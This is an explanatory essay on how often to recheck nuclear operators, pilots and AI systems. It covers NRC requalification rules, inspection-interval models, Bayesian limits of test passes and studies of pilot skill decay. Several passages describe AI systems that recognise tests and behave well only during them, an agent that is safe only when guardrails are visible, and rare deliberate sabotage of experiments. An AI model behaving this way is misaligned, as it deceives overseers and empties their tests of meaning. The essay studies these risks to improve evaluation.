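The NRC concluded that its examinations largely repeated work the plants already did. It had found that weaknesses in how a plant ran its programme were generally the root cause of poor operator performance. But it scheduled examinations according to how many people needed to renew their licences, so examiners could spend weeks at a well-run plant while a worse one waited. The new rule, which took effect on 11 March 1994, let the NRC send inspectors where it saw signs of trouble.

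In a typical inspection, two inspectors spent a week at the plant. They watched the plant's evaluators give tests, graded some of the tests in parallel, interviewed staff and reviewed how the plant had been operating. The NRC planned to inspect each programme at least every two years, but would consider skipping the visit at plants that performed well.

The NRC kept the power to examine operators itself "for cause". The cause could be an inspection that found an ineffective programme, operating problems to which operator error had contributed heavily, a low NRC rating for plant operations because of operators' performance, or allegations of serious deficiencies in training. Even then, the NRC expected to hold the examinations during the plant's next yearly round of tests.

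The NRC argued for the change partly on cost. It estimated that it would save about $1.45 million a year in 1992 dollars, roughly half of what it would otherwise have spent on the examinations. Contractors accounted for most of the saving, and the NRC's own staff time fell only from 13.5 to 11 staff-years. The NRC expected plant owners together to save another $1.24 million a year. These sums are small for a whole industry, and the NRC put more weight on its claim that inspectors would find weak programmes sooner.

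### Vermont, Illinois and the rearranged crews

The NRC received 42 comments on its proposal to end its examinations, with 36 in favor and 6 opposed. Many supporters hoped for a lighter regulatory burden. Two members of the public thought the change would make the NRC's authority over reactors look weaker, but the most substantial objections came from two states.

Vermont cited the Vermont Yankee plant, whose requalification programme the NRC had found unsatisfactory. The state said the NRC had been able to find this because the existing rule required it to examine operators. The NRC replied that its new inspections would have revealed both the discrepancies in how the plant graded its operators and broader faults in the programme.

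That reply is plausible, since parallel grading is a good way to find a lenient evaluator. But the examinations had actually caught the fault Vermont described, while the NRC was predicting what a different system would have caught. Examining operators was also part of how the NRC had learned that plants' programmes were usually to blame for operators' weaknesses.

Illinois worried more about incentives. It argued that plants kept up the quality of their training because they knew the NRC would test the result, and that without regular independent testing this quality was unlikely to last, let alone improve. It proposed routine NRC inspections of crews on the simulator and an independent test that all licensed operators would take at the same time every six years. The NRC answered that its plan already included the inspections and that it would still examine operators when it had cause. It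 did not adopt the simultaneous test.

Illinois seems to have had the stronger argument, at least in principle. Plant managers who know an outsider will test every operator have a reason to prepare every operator. Under inspection, an outside test is still possible, but only after somebody notices a problem. The 1994 rule doesn't show whether this weakened training in practice, because it contains no results from after the change.

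One supporter, a utility industry representative, noted that operators' licences came up for renewal at different times, so only some members of a crew would need the NRC examination. Plants had commonly dealt with this by putting together crews of operators whose six-year licences were close to expiring. The representative thought breaking up regular crews for the examination might harm coordination and teamwork.

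The industry wanted the examinations to end, so its comment is not neutral, but the industry was also admitting something about its own conduct. If the comment is right, the NRC sometimes graded crews that existed mainly for the test. The individual results could still be informative about each operator, but the crew results would be weak evidence of how well any regular shift would handle an accident. A developer could make the same mistake by testing an AI model alone and then using it alongside other models with different tools.

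The NRC also gave way to the plants over when they must submit their tests. It had proposed that every plant send them in at least 30 days before using them, but only one of the 42 comments favoured this. Under the final rule, plants submit tests when the NRC asks, and the NRC said it would normally ask only for those the plant planned to give during the week of an inspection. The plant therefore knows which tests the inspectors will see and may take more care over them than over the others.

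The arrangement is still in place more than thirty years later. The NRC lists requalification inspections among its examiners' tasks in the presentation *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026).

### Part 53 and the rules for new reactors

Congress and the NRC have recently made room for reactors that don't resemble today's plants. Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026 according to the NRC, is a separate set of rules for new commercial reactors, including designs that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes it as a voluntary alternative to the older licensing routes. Its requirements for operators, which appear in eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, differ from Part 55 mainly in how much each plant may decide for itself:

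| | Part 55 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of programme | At most 24 months | At most 24 months |
| Tests | Comprehensive written examination in each programme, and an operating test every year | Complete requalification examination at least every 24 months, by methods the company proposes and the NRC approves |
| After a failed test | NRC may require more training before the operator returns | Company must remove the operator from licensed duties until he or she completes any necessary retraining and passes a retake |
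| Recent practice at a power reactor | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | Enough to maintain proficiency, under a plant programme that the NRC approves |
| Return after too little practice | 40 supervised hours on shift | Steps that the plant's programme sets out |

Part 53 has no separate yearly operating test and no fixed number of shifts. This makes some sense when nobody yet knows how much the operators of a new design will have to do. Part 55's list of manipulations would be a poor fit for a reactor that has no steam generators and needs little intervention in an accident. But each plant now has to persuade the NRC that its examination is "valid and reliable", and a new plant will have little operating experience to cite as evidence.

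Part 53 is stricter than Part 55 about failure. The company must take an operator off licensed duties if the operator fails or does not finish the examination, and it has no discretion to delay. It must also let an NRC representative attend the examination and promptly send the NRC a summary of each operator's results.

The simulator's nuclear model must replicate the reactor's most recent load of fuel, so refuelling can mean updating the simulator. The company must test the simulator throughout its life and promptly correct any discrepancies, or explain why they won't affect the results. If the simulator has failed a performance test and the company hasn't corrected the fault by the time of an examination, the NRC must be able to see the test results. Part 53 also forbids anything that could compromise an examination, including careless handling of a question paper as well as deliberate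 cheating.

None of this changes the Part 55 rules for operators at existing plants. The requalification section was last amended in December 2024, and the August 2026 edition on eCFR still contains the shift minimums, the two-year programme and the yearly test.

The NRC intends to revise Part 55. In February 2026 it said it would do this through a rule on "regulatory enhancements" for reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight, which it expected to propose in April. It missed that date, and by 1 September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the proposal for 14 September and the final rule for 31 March 2027.

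The proposal reported on 11 September in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) appears to be this one. It would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but it is unclear from gHale's summary whether that includes requalification. It would also remove the expiry date from standard design approvals, which record the NRC's acceptance of a reactor design. Unlike an operator, a design cannot get out of practice, but new evidence can still show that the NRC was wrong to approve it.

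The Part 55 changes were probably still a proposal in late October. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, about using government test data in licence applications, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the executive order behind this overhaul. Operators at existing plants will requalify under the current rules until at least spring 2027, unless the NRC moves faster than its schedule.

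## Theory: how often to check, and what a pass tells

Aviation and nuclear rules set intervals ranging from 90 days to six years. Reliability engineers also have to choose how often to test equipment, such as safety valves, that can fail unnoticed until the next test. Their simplest model of this problem applies fairly well to people and less well to AI systems.

*Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) credits Barlow and Hunter with a 1960 model in which each inspection has a fixed cost and a hidden failure costs a fixed amount for each day it stays hidden. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan looked for the schedule with the lowest expected cost. They assumed that an inspection would always reveal an existing failure, whereas later models allow for checks that miss one.

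### How long a fault lasts

A fault is anything that should make a person or an AI system fail a check. For example, a captain may have lost the ability to land on one engine, or an AI system may have started reporting only the experiments that worked. Faults arise at random at a rate r, checks happen at intervals of T, and each check detects an existing fault with probability d, the detection rate.

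A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two checks, so the next check is on average T/2 away. If checks never miss, that is the whole delay, as the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also finds. Each miss adds another T. It takes 1/d checks on average to catch a fault, and all but the first of them add a full interval, so the mean undetected time is

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

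For a yearly check that catches 80 per cent of faults, this comes to 12 × 0.75, or 9 months. The average fault lasts 18 months if the check catches half of them, and four and a half years if it catches a fifth. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) uses an equivalent expression for fallible checks.

In the model, a pass also becomes less reliable as the next check approaches. If 2 per cent of fit pilots develop a fault each year and all pilots take that yearly check, the chance that a given pilot is unfit eventually rises each year from about 0.5 per cent just after a pass to about 2.5 per cent just before the next check.

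### Choosing the interval

Let each check cost c, and let an undetected fault do harm h per unit of time. Per year, the airline or developer then spends c/T on checks and can expect harm of r h T(1/d − 1/2). A longer interval lowers the first amount and raises the second, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal:

T = √[c / (r h (1/d − 1/2))].

Suppose, with invented but not absurd figures, that a check costs $5,000, an unfit captain does expected harm of $1 million a year, and r and d are still 2 per cent and 80 per cent. The best interval is then about seven months, at a total cost of roughly $17,300 a year. Yearly checks would cost $20,000, only 15 per cent more. In general, doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by 25 per cent. This tolerance is useful because nobody knows h very well.

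For a pilot, h comes mostly from rare emergencies. Munford makes this argument about fire-fighting equipment. Broken equipment does no harm until there is a fire, so the penalty per day is the harm from facing a fire without it multiplied by the daily chance of a fire. Likewise, an unfit captain may fly safely for years if no engine fails.

A faulty AI researcher does damage more steadily, and Munford's second cost model fits it better. In that model, a production line goes out of adjustment at an unknown time, so the factory has to scrap or rework everything made since the last good inspection. Similarly, a developer that finds a fault in its AI system would have to re-examine all the research the system has done since its last pass. Even with perfect checks, treating all that work as suspect shortens the best interval between checks by about 30 per cent. If checks catch only 80 per cent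 of faults, one in five of the faults they eventually find was already there at the previous pass, so the developer would also have to re-examine work from before that pass.

Because the best interval varies with the inverse square root of the harm, four times the harm only halves the interval. Improving the test can be worth more than testing more often. When each check is run at its own best interval, one that catches 80 per cent of faults is worth up to about 2.7 times the price of one that catches 40 per cent.

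Some checks aren't worth running. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a letter in a journal of operations research, gives a rule for identifying them from the penalty costs and the likelihood of detection. A developer who will replace a model in three weeks has little reason to run an expensive check on it now, unless the model is helping to build its replacement.

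### Where the assumptions strain

The formula for the best interval relies on faults being rare compared with checks, but it is still reasonably accurate when they are only fairly rare. Kaio and Osaki calculate the best schedule for a system that fails after 50 units of time on average, with checks that miss one failure in ten. The first check should come after 15.1 units and the rest every 13.4 units, while the simple formula gives an interval of 14.3 units throughout.

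The first interval is longer because the system is known to work at the start, whereas after a pass it may have a fault that the check missed. This reasoning does not apply to a new AI model, because training itself may have produced a fault, so there is no case for a long first term.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 5 per cent of fit pilots fail a check and each failure costs $20,000 in retraining and cover, false alarms add an average of $1,000 to the cost of each check, and the best interval in the example rises from about seven months to seven and a half.

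The assumption of a constant fault rate is harder to defend. Munford thinks it is reasonable for accidental damage but not for anything that ages. Researchers have measured how fast pilots' skills fade without practice. When the fault rate varies, the textbook's chapter *Inspection Policies* gives a convenient approximation, in which the number of checks per month should be proportional to the square root of the current fault rate. Somebody four times as likely as usual to develop a fault should take checks twice as often.

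Nobody knows r for AI systems. Reliable equipment rarely fails its tests, so testing a single piece reveals little about its fault rate. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a component with two dangerous hidden faults per million hours, which would pass about 56 yearly tests before its first fault. A site with 25 such components would find a fault roughly every second year. An airline with thousands of pilots can learn a fault rate in much the same way, but a developer with one new model has something closer to a single component, even if the model runs as thousands of identical copies.

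One response is to plan for the worst case. Munford describes a 1961 result by Derman that assumes only that the system will fail by some known date, and finds the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives another worst-case solution. With these schedules, the developer doesn't have to guess r but still has to assign a number to the harm.

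The model also assumes that whoever finds a fault repairs it. A pilot who lands badly on one engine can repair the fault with more practice. A developer who retrains an AI model until it passes the failed test might remove the whole fault or only the part that the test could detect. Removing only that part is worse than no repair, because the next check will find nothing while the rest of the fault remains.

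### What a pass tells

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a pass should reassure an employer. The calculation uses the probability, estimated before the check, that the person is unfit, and the pass rates of fit and unfit people.

If an airline has 1,000 pilots, 100 of them unfit, and 95 per cent of fit pilots and 20 per cent of unfit pilots pass its check, then 855 fit pilots and 20 unfit ones will pass. About 2.3 per cent of those who pass will be unfit, compared with 10 per cent of all the pilots. If unfit pilots also passed 95 per cent of the time, 95 of the 950 who passed would be unfit, which is still 10 per cent. The airline would learn nothing about a pilot's fitness from a pass, even though the pass rate would be 95 per cent instead of 87.5 per cent.

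A pilot who fails may still be fit to fly. In the first case, 80 unfit pilots and 45 fit ones fail, so more than a third of those who fail are fit. This is a fair argument for letting people retake the test.

A pass multiplies the odds of unfitness by the ratio of the two pass rates, which here is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. One example compares a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 with a model that does so half as often. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the model being tested was the worse one should still see a chance of about 8 per cent.

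Common faults are much easier to rule out than rare ones. If the two possible fault rates are one in 100 and one in 200, 458 clean responses cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. By Kaur's formula, it takes about 139,000 clean responses to halve those odds when the rates are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000. An AI system that sabotaged one experiment in 100,000 could therefore pass any test of ordinary size, and it might choose the most important experiment to sabotage.

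A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones avoids this problem. If a testing campaign would flag 90 per cent of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of safe ones, a single clean result cuts the odds that a model is dangerous ninefold. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean responses in the one-in-1,000 example. A campaign that flagged 90 per cent of both would give no evidence at all, even though it would catch most dangerous models. Kaur's rates are illustrative and do not describe any real campaign.

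### Passing the same test again

Repeating a check helps a lot if each attempt is a fresh chance to catch the fault, but hardly at all if the check can't detect it. In the example above, the 20 per cent of unfit pilots who pass might have been lucky that day, or they might have a weakness the check doesn't test.

| Passes in a row | Chance of being unfit if misses are luck | Chance of being unfit if misses come from a blind spot |
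|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The last column rises slightly because a fit pilot occasionally fails on a bad day, while a pilot whose only fault is in the test's blind spot always passes. Another pass on the same test should therefore not reassure the airline, which would do better to use a different test, such as a line check.

Assuming that misses are independent can lead to far too much confidence in conclusions about AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) criticises a naive safety argument that makes this assumption. The argument supposes that an AI is as likely to be misaligned as not, and that a misaligned AI has a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on each task, independently of the others. If the AI passes all of about a thousand tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below one in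 20,000. But the argument treats the AI's strategy as fixed. If a misaligned AI can recognise every test and behaves well in all of them, it passes as reliably as an aligned one, so the odds stay at 50:50.

A check can miss unsafe behavior even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. The agent keeps to the safe route during evaluation, when guardrails are visible, but takes a shortcut through the lava when they are absent. Any number of passes with the guardrails in place would be good evidence only of how the agent behaves with them.

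Tests of safety equipment have blind spots for practical reasons. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Testing and Maintenance* that nobody would test the fire detectors on an offshore platform by starting a fire. Some faults therefore show up only in a real emergency or a complete overhaul.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, distinguish two meanings of a figure such as 80 per cent coverage. It may be the chance that a test catches whatever fault is present, like d in the simple model, or the share of faults that the test is able to catch. One of their examples has yearly tests with 80 per cent coverage and an overhaul every ten years. Under the first meaning, faults last 9 months on average. Under the second, four-fifths of faults last an average of six months and the rest an average of five years, so the overall mean is nearly 17 months. Testing twice as often would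 halve the mean under the first meaning but reduce it only to about 14 months under the second.

The same slides describe supplementing full tests with cheaper, partial ones. Closing a shutdown valve completely may mean stopping the plant, which costs money and carries its own risks, so operators sometimes move the valve a fifth of the way to see whether it is stuck. If this partial test reveals 80 per cent of faults and a full test each year finds the rest, doing the partial test every two months cuts the mean time a fault goes undetected from six months to two. Redwood Research similarly suggests using cheap tests for everyday development of AI systems and more accurate, expensive ones from time to time.

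Using the partial tests to justify fewer full ones would be risky if the plant overestimated how many faults the partial tests reveal. On these figures, it could put off the full test for more than four years and keep the old average of six months. But if the partial test revealed only half of all faults, the average would be over 13 months. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that even a perfect formula can't make up for an unrealistic coverage figure, and a developer who has never seen a real failure of its AI system has little evidence for estimating coverage.

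### Dates and changes

The analysis so far has assumed that faults arise evenly over time. In an AI system, faults are more likely to arise when the system is changed, so the best time to check is right after a change, before the system returns to work.

In this hypothetical example, a developer makes four changes a year at irregular times. Each change has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault, and faults from other causes occur at a rate of 2 per cent a year. A check catches 80 per cent of faults, and its misses are independent. The figures below are the expected number of days a year on which the system runs with an undetected fault.

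| When the developer checks | If it notices every change | If it notices half the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 15 days | 15 days |
| After each change it notices | 7 days | 32 days |
| After each change it notices, and every six months | 4 days | 13 days |

When the developer notices every change, checking after each one halves the time spent faulty, with the same four checks a year. When it notices only half, that policy becomes the worst in the table, partly because it produces only two checks a year. Combining two checks after changes with two on fixed dates does slightly better than four on fixed dates. The invented rates matter less than the proportion of changes that go unnoticed, and an outside company might alter a tool or a data source without telling the developer.

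Structural engineers also mix the two approaches. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) describes inspections at regular times and inspections triggered when the estimated risk of failure, or a sensor reading, crosses a threshold. It reports that, for single components, both simple rules have cost about as much as schedules from far more complex calculations.

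A check can also combine a date with a trigger. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) criticises fixed intervals for causing unnecessary and expensive inspections, and sets each inspection date so that the chance of failure before then stays below a limit. For the developer above, a 5 per cent limit would allow a term of about 12 weeks. News of a risky change would bring the date forward.

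### At fifty times human speed

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much work an AI system has done. Redwood Research imagines people handing over safety work to AI systems that run at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, a system would do 350 human-days of work in a week and 50 human-years of work between yearly checks.

How far this should shorten the interval depends on what causes faults. If both the chance of a new fault and the harm done by an existing one grow with the amount of work, r and h each rise fiftyfold and the best interval falls to a fiftieth, so a yearly check becomes roughly a weekly one. Redwood Research worries that an AI's alignment could drift over long stretches of work, which would produce faults in this way. If faults come only from changes that people make at their usual pace, only h rises. The best interval then shrinks by a factor of about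 seven (the square root of 50), and a yearly check becomes one every 52 days.

Both calculations assume that a check costs the same as before and takes no time. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* works out schedules for tests that take time and can miss faults. For a fast AI system, the time may matter more than the price. If human reviewers need two weeks to run a check and the system keeps working, it will do 700 human-days of research before they have a result. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, which is near the low end of what Redwood Research has in mind, that becomes 700,000 human-days. Because the copies share parameters, a single fault could affect all of that research.

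## Experiments on fading skill, predictable tests and examiners' agreement

How often to check someone depends on how quickly people lose the skill and how reliably a check detects the loss. Researchers measure skill loss by training people, leaving them without practice for months and testing them again. Measuring a check's reliability is harder, because researchers must know who is unfit before they can count how many unfit people pass.

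### Two years after certification

Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983), in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, followed 42 FAA employees who had recently earned private pilot certificates. The pilots flew the same test at certification and 8, 16 and 24 months later. It took about three hours in a small Cessna and covered 29 tasks. A check pilot marked each measured item, such as speed or heading, as an error if it fell outside a set tolerance. By 16 months the average error rate had risen by 29 percentage points, to 38 per cent.

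Many of the pilots went on to train to fly on instruments, some earlier than others, which allowed an unplanned comparison. One group did about 40 hours of this training before the 8-month check, and its error rate at that check was 5.8 points higher than at certification. The error rate rose 20.3 points in a second group, which had barely begun the training, and 26.6 points in a third, which never took it. Over the next eight months, the first group stopped training on instruments and its error rate rose another 21.5 points, while the second group did most of its training and its error rate rose 8.9 points. Between 16 and 24 months, neither group's error rate changed by a statistically significant amount.

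Extra training therefore seems to have postponed the loss of skill but not prevented it, and most of the loss came within about eight months of the last serious practice. In the simple inspection model, faults arise evenly over time, so a perfect check every 24 months would find them an average of 12 months after they arise. If most people who will fall below the standard do so by the eighth month, the average delay before a check finds them is at least 16 months.

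The instrument training also helped with tasks it did not include. At the 8-month check, the early group made fewer errors than the second group on all nine of these tasks, including forced landings and short-field landings, and the difference was statistically significant for six. This is some evidence that regular flying maintains skill in more than the particular manoeuvres a pilot practises.

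Some skills lasted much better than others. The table gives the percentage of items that pilots performed correctly on eight of the tasks.

| Task | Certification | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine and pre-take-off check | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| Radio communications | 100 | 93 | 87 | 74 |
| Engine failure in flight | 92 | 88 | 67 | 77 |
| Forced landing | 95 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
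| Recovery from a stall on approach | 98 | 84 | 80 | 76 |
| Landing at a field without a control tower | 94 | 68 | 55 | 51 |
| Steep turns | 79 | 54 | 51 | 38 |
| Turning by magnetic compass | 74 | 51 | 40 | 33 |

Performance on the pre-take-off check hardly declined, because pilots read it from a checklist. Landing skill declined sharply, which modestly supports the rule that airline pilots must make three landings every 90 days. Pilots' handling of engine failures and forced landings declined less than their ordinary landings, though an error in one of these emergencies could do far more harm, and the scores count all errors equally. Pilots had performed the tasks that declined most by 16 months on only about 30 per cent of their flights, compared with 70 per cent for the tasks that declined least. They had also rated the first set as harder, so lack of practice may not fully explain the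 difference.

Many of the errors were in memory or procedure rather than handling. At the 24-month check, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, and 70 per cent entered at least one stall exercise incorrectly.

The pilots were poor judges of which skills they had lost. They rated themselves on each task before and after the flight at eight months, and their ratings gave a moderately good idea of how well they flew overall but not of how they did on particular tasks. A pilot who feels rusty may well be right, but an instructor should choose what she practises. Scores on a written test also fell over the eight months but were unrelated to errors in the air. That is a good reason for nuclear regulators to require an operating test as well as a written examination.

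These pilots were beginners, and by the last check they had gone more than five months on average without flying, whereas a working airline pilot flies most weeks. Only 21 of the original 42 took the last check, and pilots were not randomly assigned to the early and late training groups. We can therefore infer little about airline captains from the exact figures, but the order in which skills fade may apply more generally.

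### Pooling the experiments

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from earlier experiments, with a total sample of 8,719. The average loss of skill was 0.95 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differ). If scores follow a bell curve, a person in the middle of the group at the end of training would later score higher than only about 17 per cent of the group had at the end of training.

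Skill loss generally grew with time, but not steadily. People lost 1.01 standard deviations within a week, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.27 after more than a year. The last figure comes from three results. Of the full set of results, 88 per cent came from laboratories, where volunteers often learn tasks they have no reason to remember.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on literature of the same age but counted only skills that end in a physical action. The loss of accuracy within a week shrank to 0.13. Tatel then added the research published since, for a total of 457 sources, and estimated how much people lose when they rarely or never use a skill:

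| Loss in standard deviations | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| Mixed measures | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

Tatel estimates that someone in the middle of the group for accuracy drops to about the 24th percentile after six months without practice and the 12th after a year. These periods happen to match the main intervals in the US airline rules. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 11 months for mixed measures and 13 months for speed.

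Tatel's estimates of skill loss rise by the same amount each month, whereas Childs and colleagues found that skill dropped steeply and then levelled off. Childs's curve is probably the better guide to how one person loses skill, because it is based on the same pilots over time. Tatel compared different people doing different tasks, and nearly half of the intervals in those studies were shorter than a week. Tatel's straight line is still useful as a rough average over many skills.

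An average of this kind is a weak basis for setting anyone's interval between checks, because time without practice explained only 5 to 15 per cent of the variation in Tatel's results, depending on the measure. Most of the rest must come from differences between tasks, people and methods.

Skill at mental tasks seems to fade faster than skill at physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for tasks that depend mainly on perception, problem-solving or decisions, and 0.75 for those that depend mainly on strength or coordination. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also links greater mental demands with greater loss.

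The two analyses disagree about tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a preflight check. Arthur and colleagues had expected people to forget these faster than continuous tasks such as tracking a target, but found the opposite. The later analysis supports their expectation. One possible reason for the conflict is that a fixed sequence is easy to forget but also easy to write down, as with the pilots who read their pre-take-off checks from a list.

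### What working airline pilots keep

Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, including 623 in the past year. They flew parts of a trip with different amounts of automation, at an airport most of them had never used.

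The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. In one set of arrivals, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. They went off course once in 48 opportunities, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. They did worse at holding their speed when they had to break off an approach and climb away, straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 14 times out of 64 across two levels of automation.

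The pilots had more trouble when the researchers took away the flight management computer, which normally follows the planned route, and had them navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven missed or misplaced the point for abandoning the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three went below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. None of the 16 had been practising this kind of navigation.

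Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that following what the computer is doing preserves a pilot's skill, which otherwise gradually fades. That is plausible, but pilots who concentrate poorly might make more errors regardless of how they use automation.

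The experiment had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it measured their skill that day rather than how much they had lost. The job was also harder than usual because the copilot worked for the researchers and would not point out mistakes. Still, the contrast between hand-flying and keeping track of the flight agrees with the pooled results, and the 16 pilots were far more experienced than most participants in skill experiments.

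Airline pilots who stop flying altogether may show a similar contrast. Researchers studying pilots who returned from long absences found that knowledge of the automation was especially easy to lose, and that those away for one to two years were slightly slower to gather and combine information. Time away did not fully explain the differences.

### One interval for many skills

An airline that checked every skill at the same interval would check some too often and others too seldom. Suppose it ran every check once a year. It would learn little from testing the normal landings of a captain who lands several times a week. But she might not have worked out the aircraft's position without a computer since her last course, so a year may be far too long between checks of that skill.

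The case for regularly testing a skill depends on both how it fades and how much harm losing it would cause. A regulator can reasonably test pilots every year on their response to an engine failure on take-off, even if that skill fades slowly. A skill that fades quickly may not need a test at all if people can easily look up what to do or hand the task to a colleague.

Airlines under the Advanced Qualification Program can already use first-look grades to set the interval between checks for each skill. The experiments support this approach and suggest starting with the mental tasks. A developer cannot apply the rates at which human skills fade to an AI model, which does not lose skill from lack of practice.

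### Tests that pilots can see coming

Developers might learn more from research on how much good results depend on the form of the test. Arthur and colleagues compared retests that repeated the original location and procedure with retests that changed something. Skill fell by an average of 0.94 standard deviations when the conditions were the same and 2.07 when they differed. Only four of the 178 results came from changed conditions, so the second figure is very rough. But if the true gap is even half as large, people who do well on a familiar retest may have kept much less usable skill than one would infer from their scores.

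In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Casner, Geven and K. T. Williams gave airline pilots emergencies such as stalls and engine failures in a 747 simulator. Some came in the form that pilots know from training, and others came when the pilots had no reason to expect them. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and in much the same way as each other. Their responses to the unexpected versions were poorer and varied more.

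The emergencies were of the same kind in both cases, so the pilots did not simply lack a drill. In the familiar version, they already knew from the setting which drill to use. A captain who knows that the examiner is about to simulate an engine failure has to control the aircraft but has little to diagnose. On an ordinary flight, she has to notice the problem, decide what it is and overcome her surprise, perhaps while talking to the cabin crew.

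In the 2014 experiment, pilots almost always noticed a problem but did not always deal with it. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified failed instruments, then introduced three faults. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter on the pilot's own side began to lag, only 11 of the 16 pilots visibly checked it against the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

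The last fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, so the pilots had no correct one to compare the others with. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of them solved the problem after at most two warnings, but the other half had between four and 13.

Seven of the pilots had said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Or perhaps the training covered just a few well-known failures, which would help a pilot recognise those and not much else.

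Researchers trained one group of pilots on varied problems that came without warning and another group on problems that followed a predictable pattern. The first group later coped better with an unexpected situation, but there was no significant difference between the groups in the control tests. An examiner who had used only the control tests would probably have judged the two kinds of training equally good.

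Airlines still have reasons not to make every check a surprise. Pilots who face different problems are hard to compare, and a surprise stops working once the first crew has described it to others. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to break, even if they do not know what. The familiar engine failure is still a useful test of whether a pilot can fly the aircraft on one engine, but it does not show that she would recognise the failure at once on a quiet night flight.

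*Procedural skill retention and decay* advises researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the retest. A pilot who flies a poor first approach and a good third one has shown that she can recover the skill quickly. That is useful if she gets a practice approach before the real one, but in an emergency she will not. The review also recommends looking at speed and accuracy together, because someone may take twice as long over a checklist as before without making more errors.

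### Whether another examiner would agree

The person grading a test can also make its results misleading. Earlier research on private pilots had relied on subjective ratings. Childs and colleagues tried to keep opinion out of their scores by writing a handbook that defined an error for every item. The check pilot practised using it on a member of the research team while a second researcher watched from the back seat.

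That check pilot then graded every test flight in the study. This removed differences between examiners but also made them impossible to measure. If he had become stricter over the two years, the pilots would have seemed to lose skill even if they had not. Greater strictness towards everyone can't explain why the early group did much better than the second group at 8 months and then declined much faster, but it could have made the overall loss look larger than it was.

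Researchers can measure agreement by recording one crew in the simulator and having many examiners grade the recording separately. Because every examiner sees the same performance, any difference in the grades comes from the examiners. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two examiners give the same result, but this can be high by chance alone when almost everyone passes, as in the NRC's comparison of its grades with the plants'.

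Suppose two examiners each watch recordings of the same 100 crews and pass 90 of them. They agree about 90 crews, compared with about 82 by chance. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

On this scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The examiners in the example each fail ten crews, but only five crews fail with both, so half of the crews that one examiner fails would have passed with the other. If the airline fails a crew whenever either examiner does, 15 crews fail, compared with five if it requires both to agree. Failing more crews catches more of the unfit ones but also fails more fit ones, and the airline cannot tell from the recordings alone which of the disputed crews were unfit.

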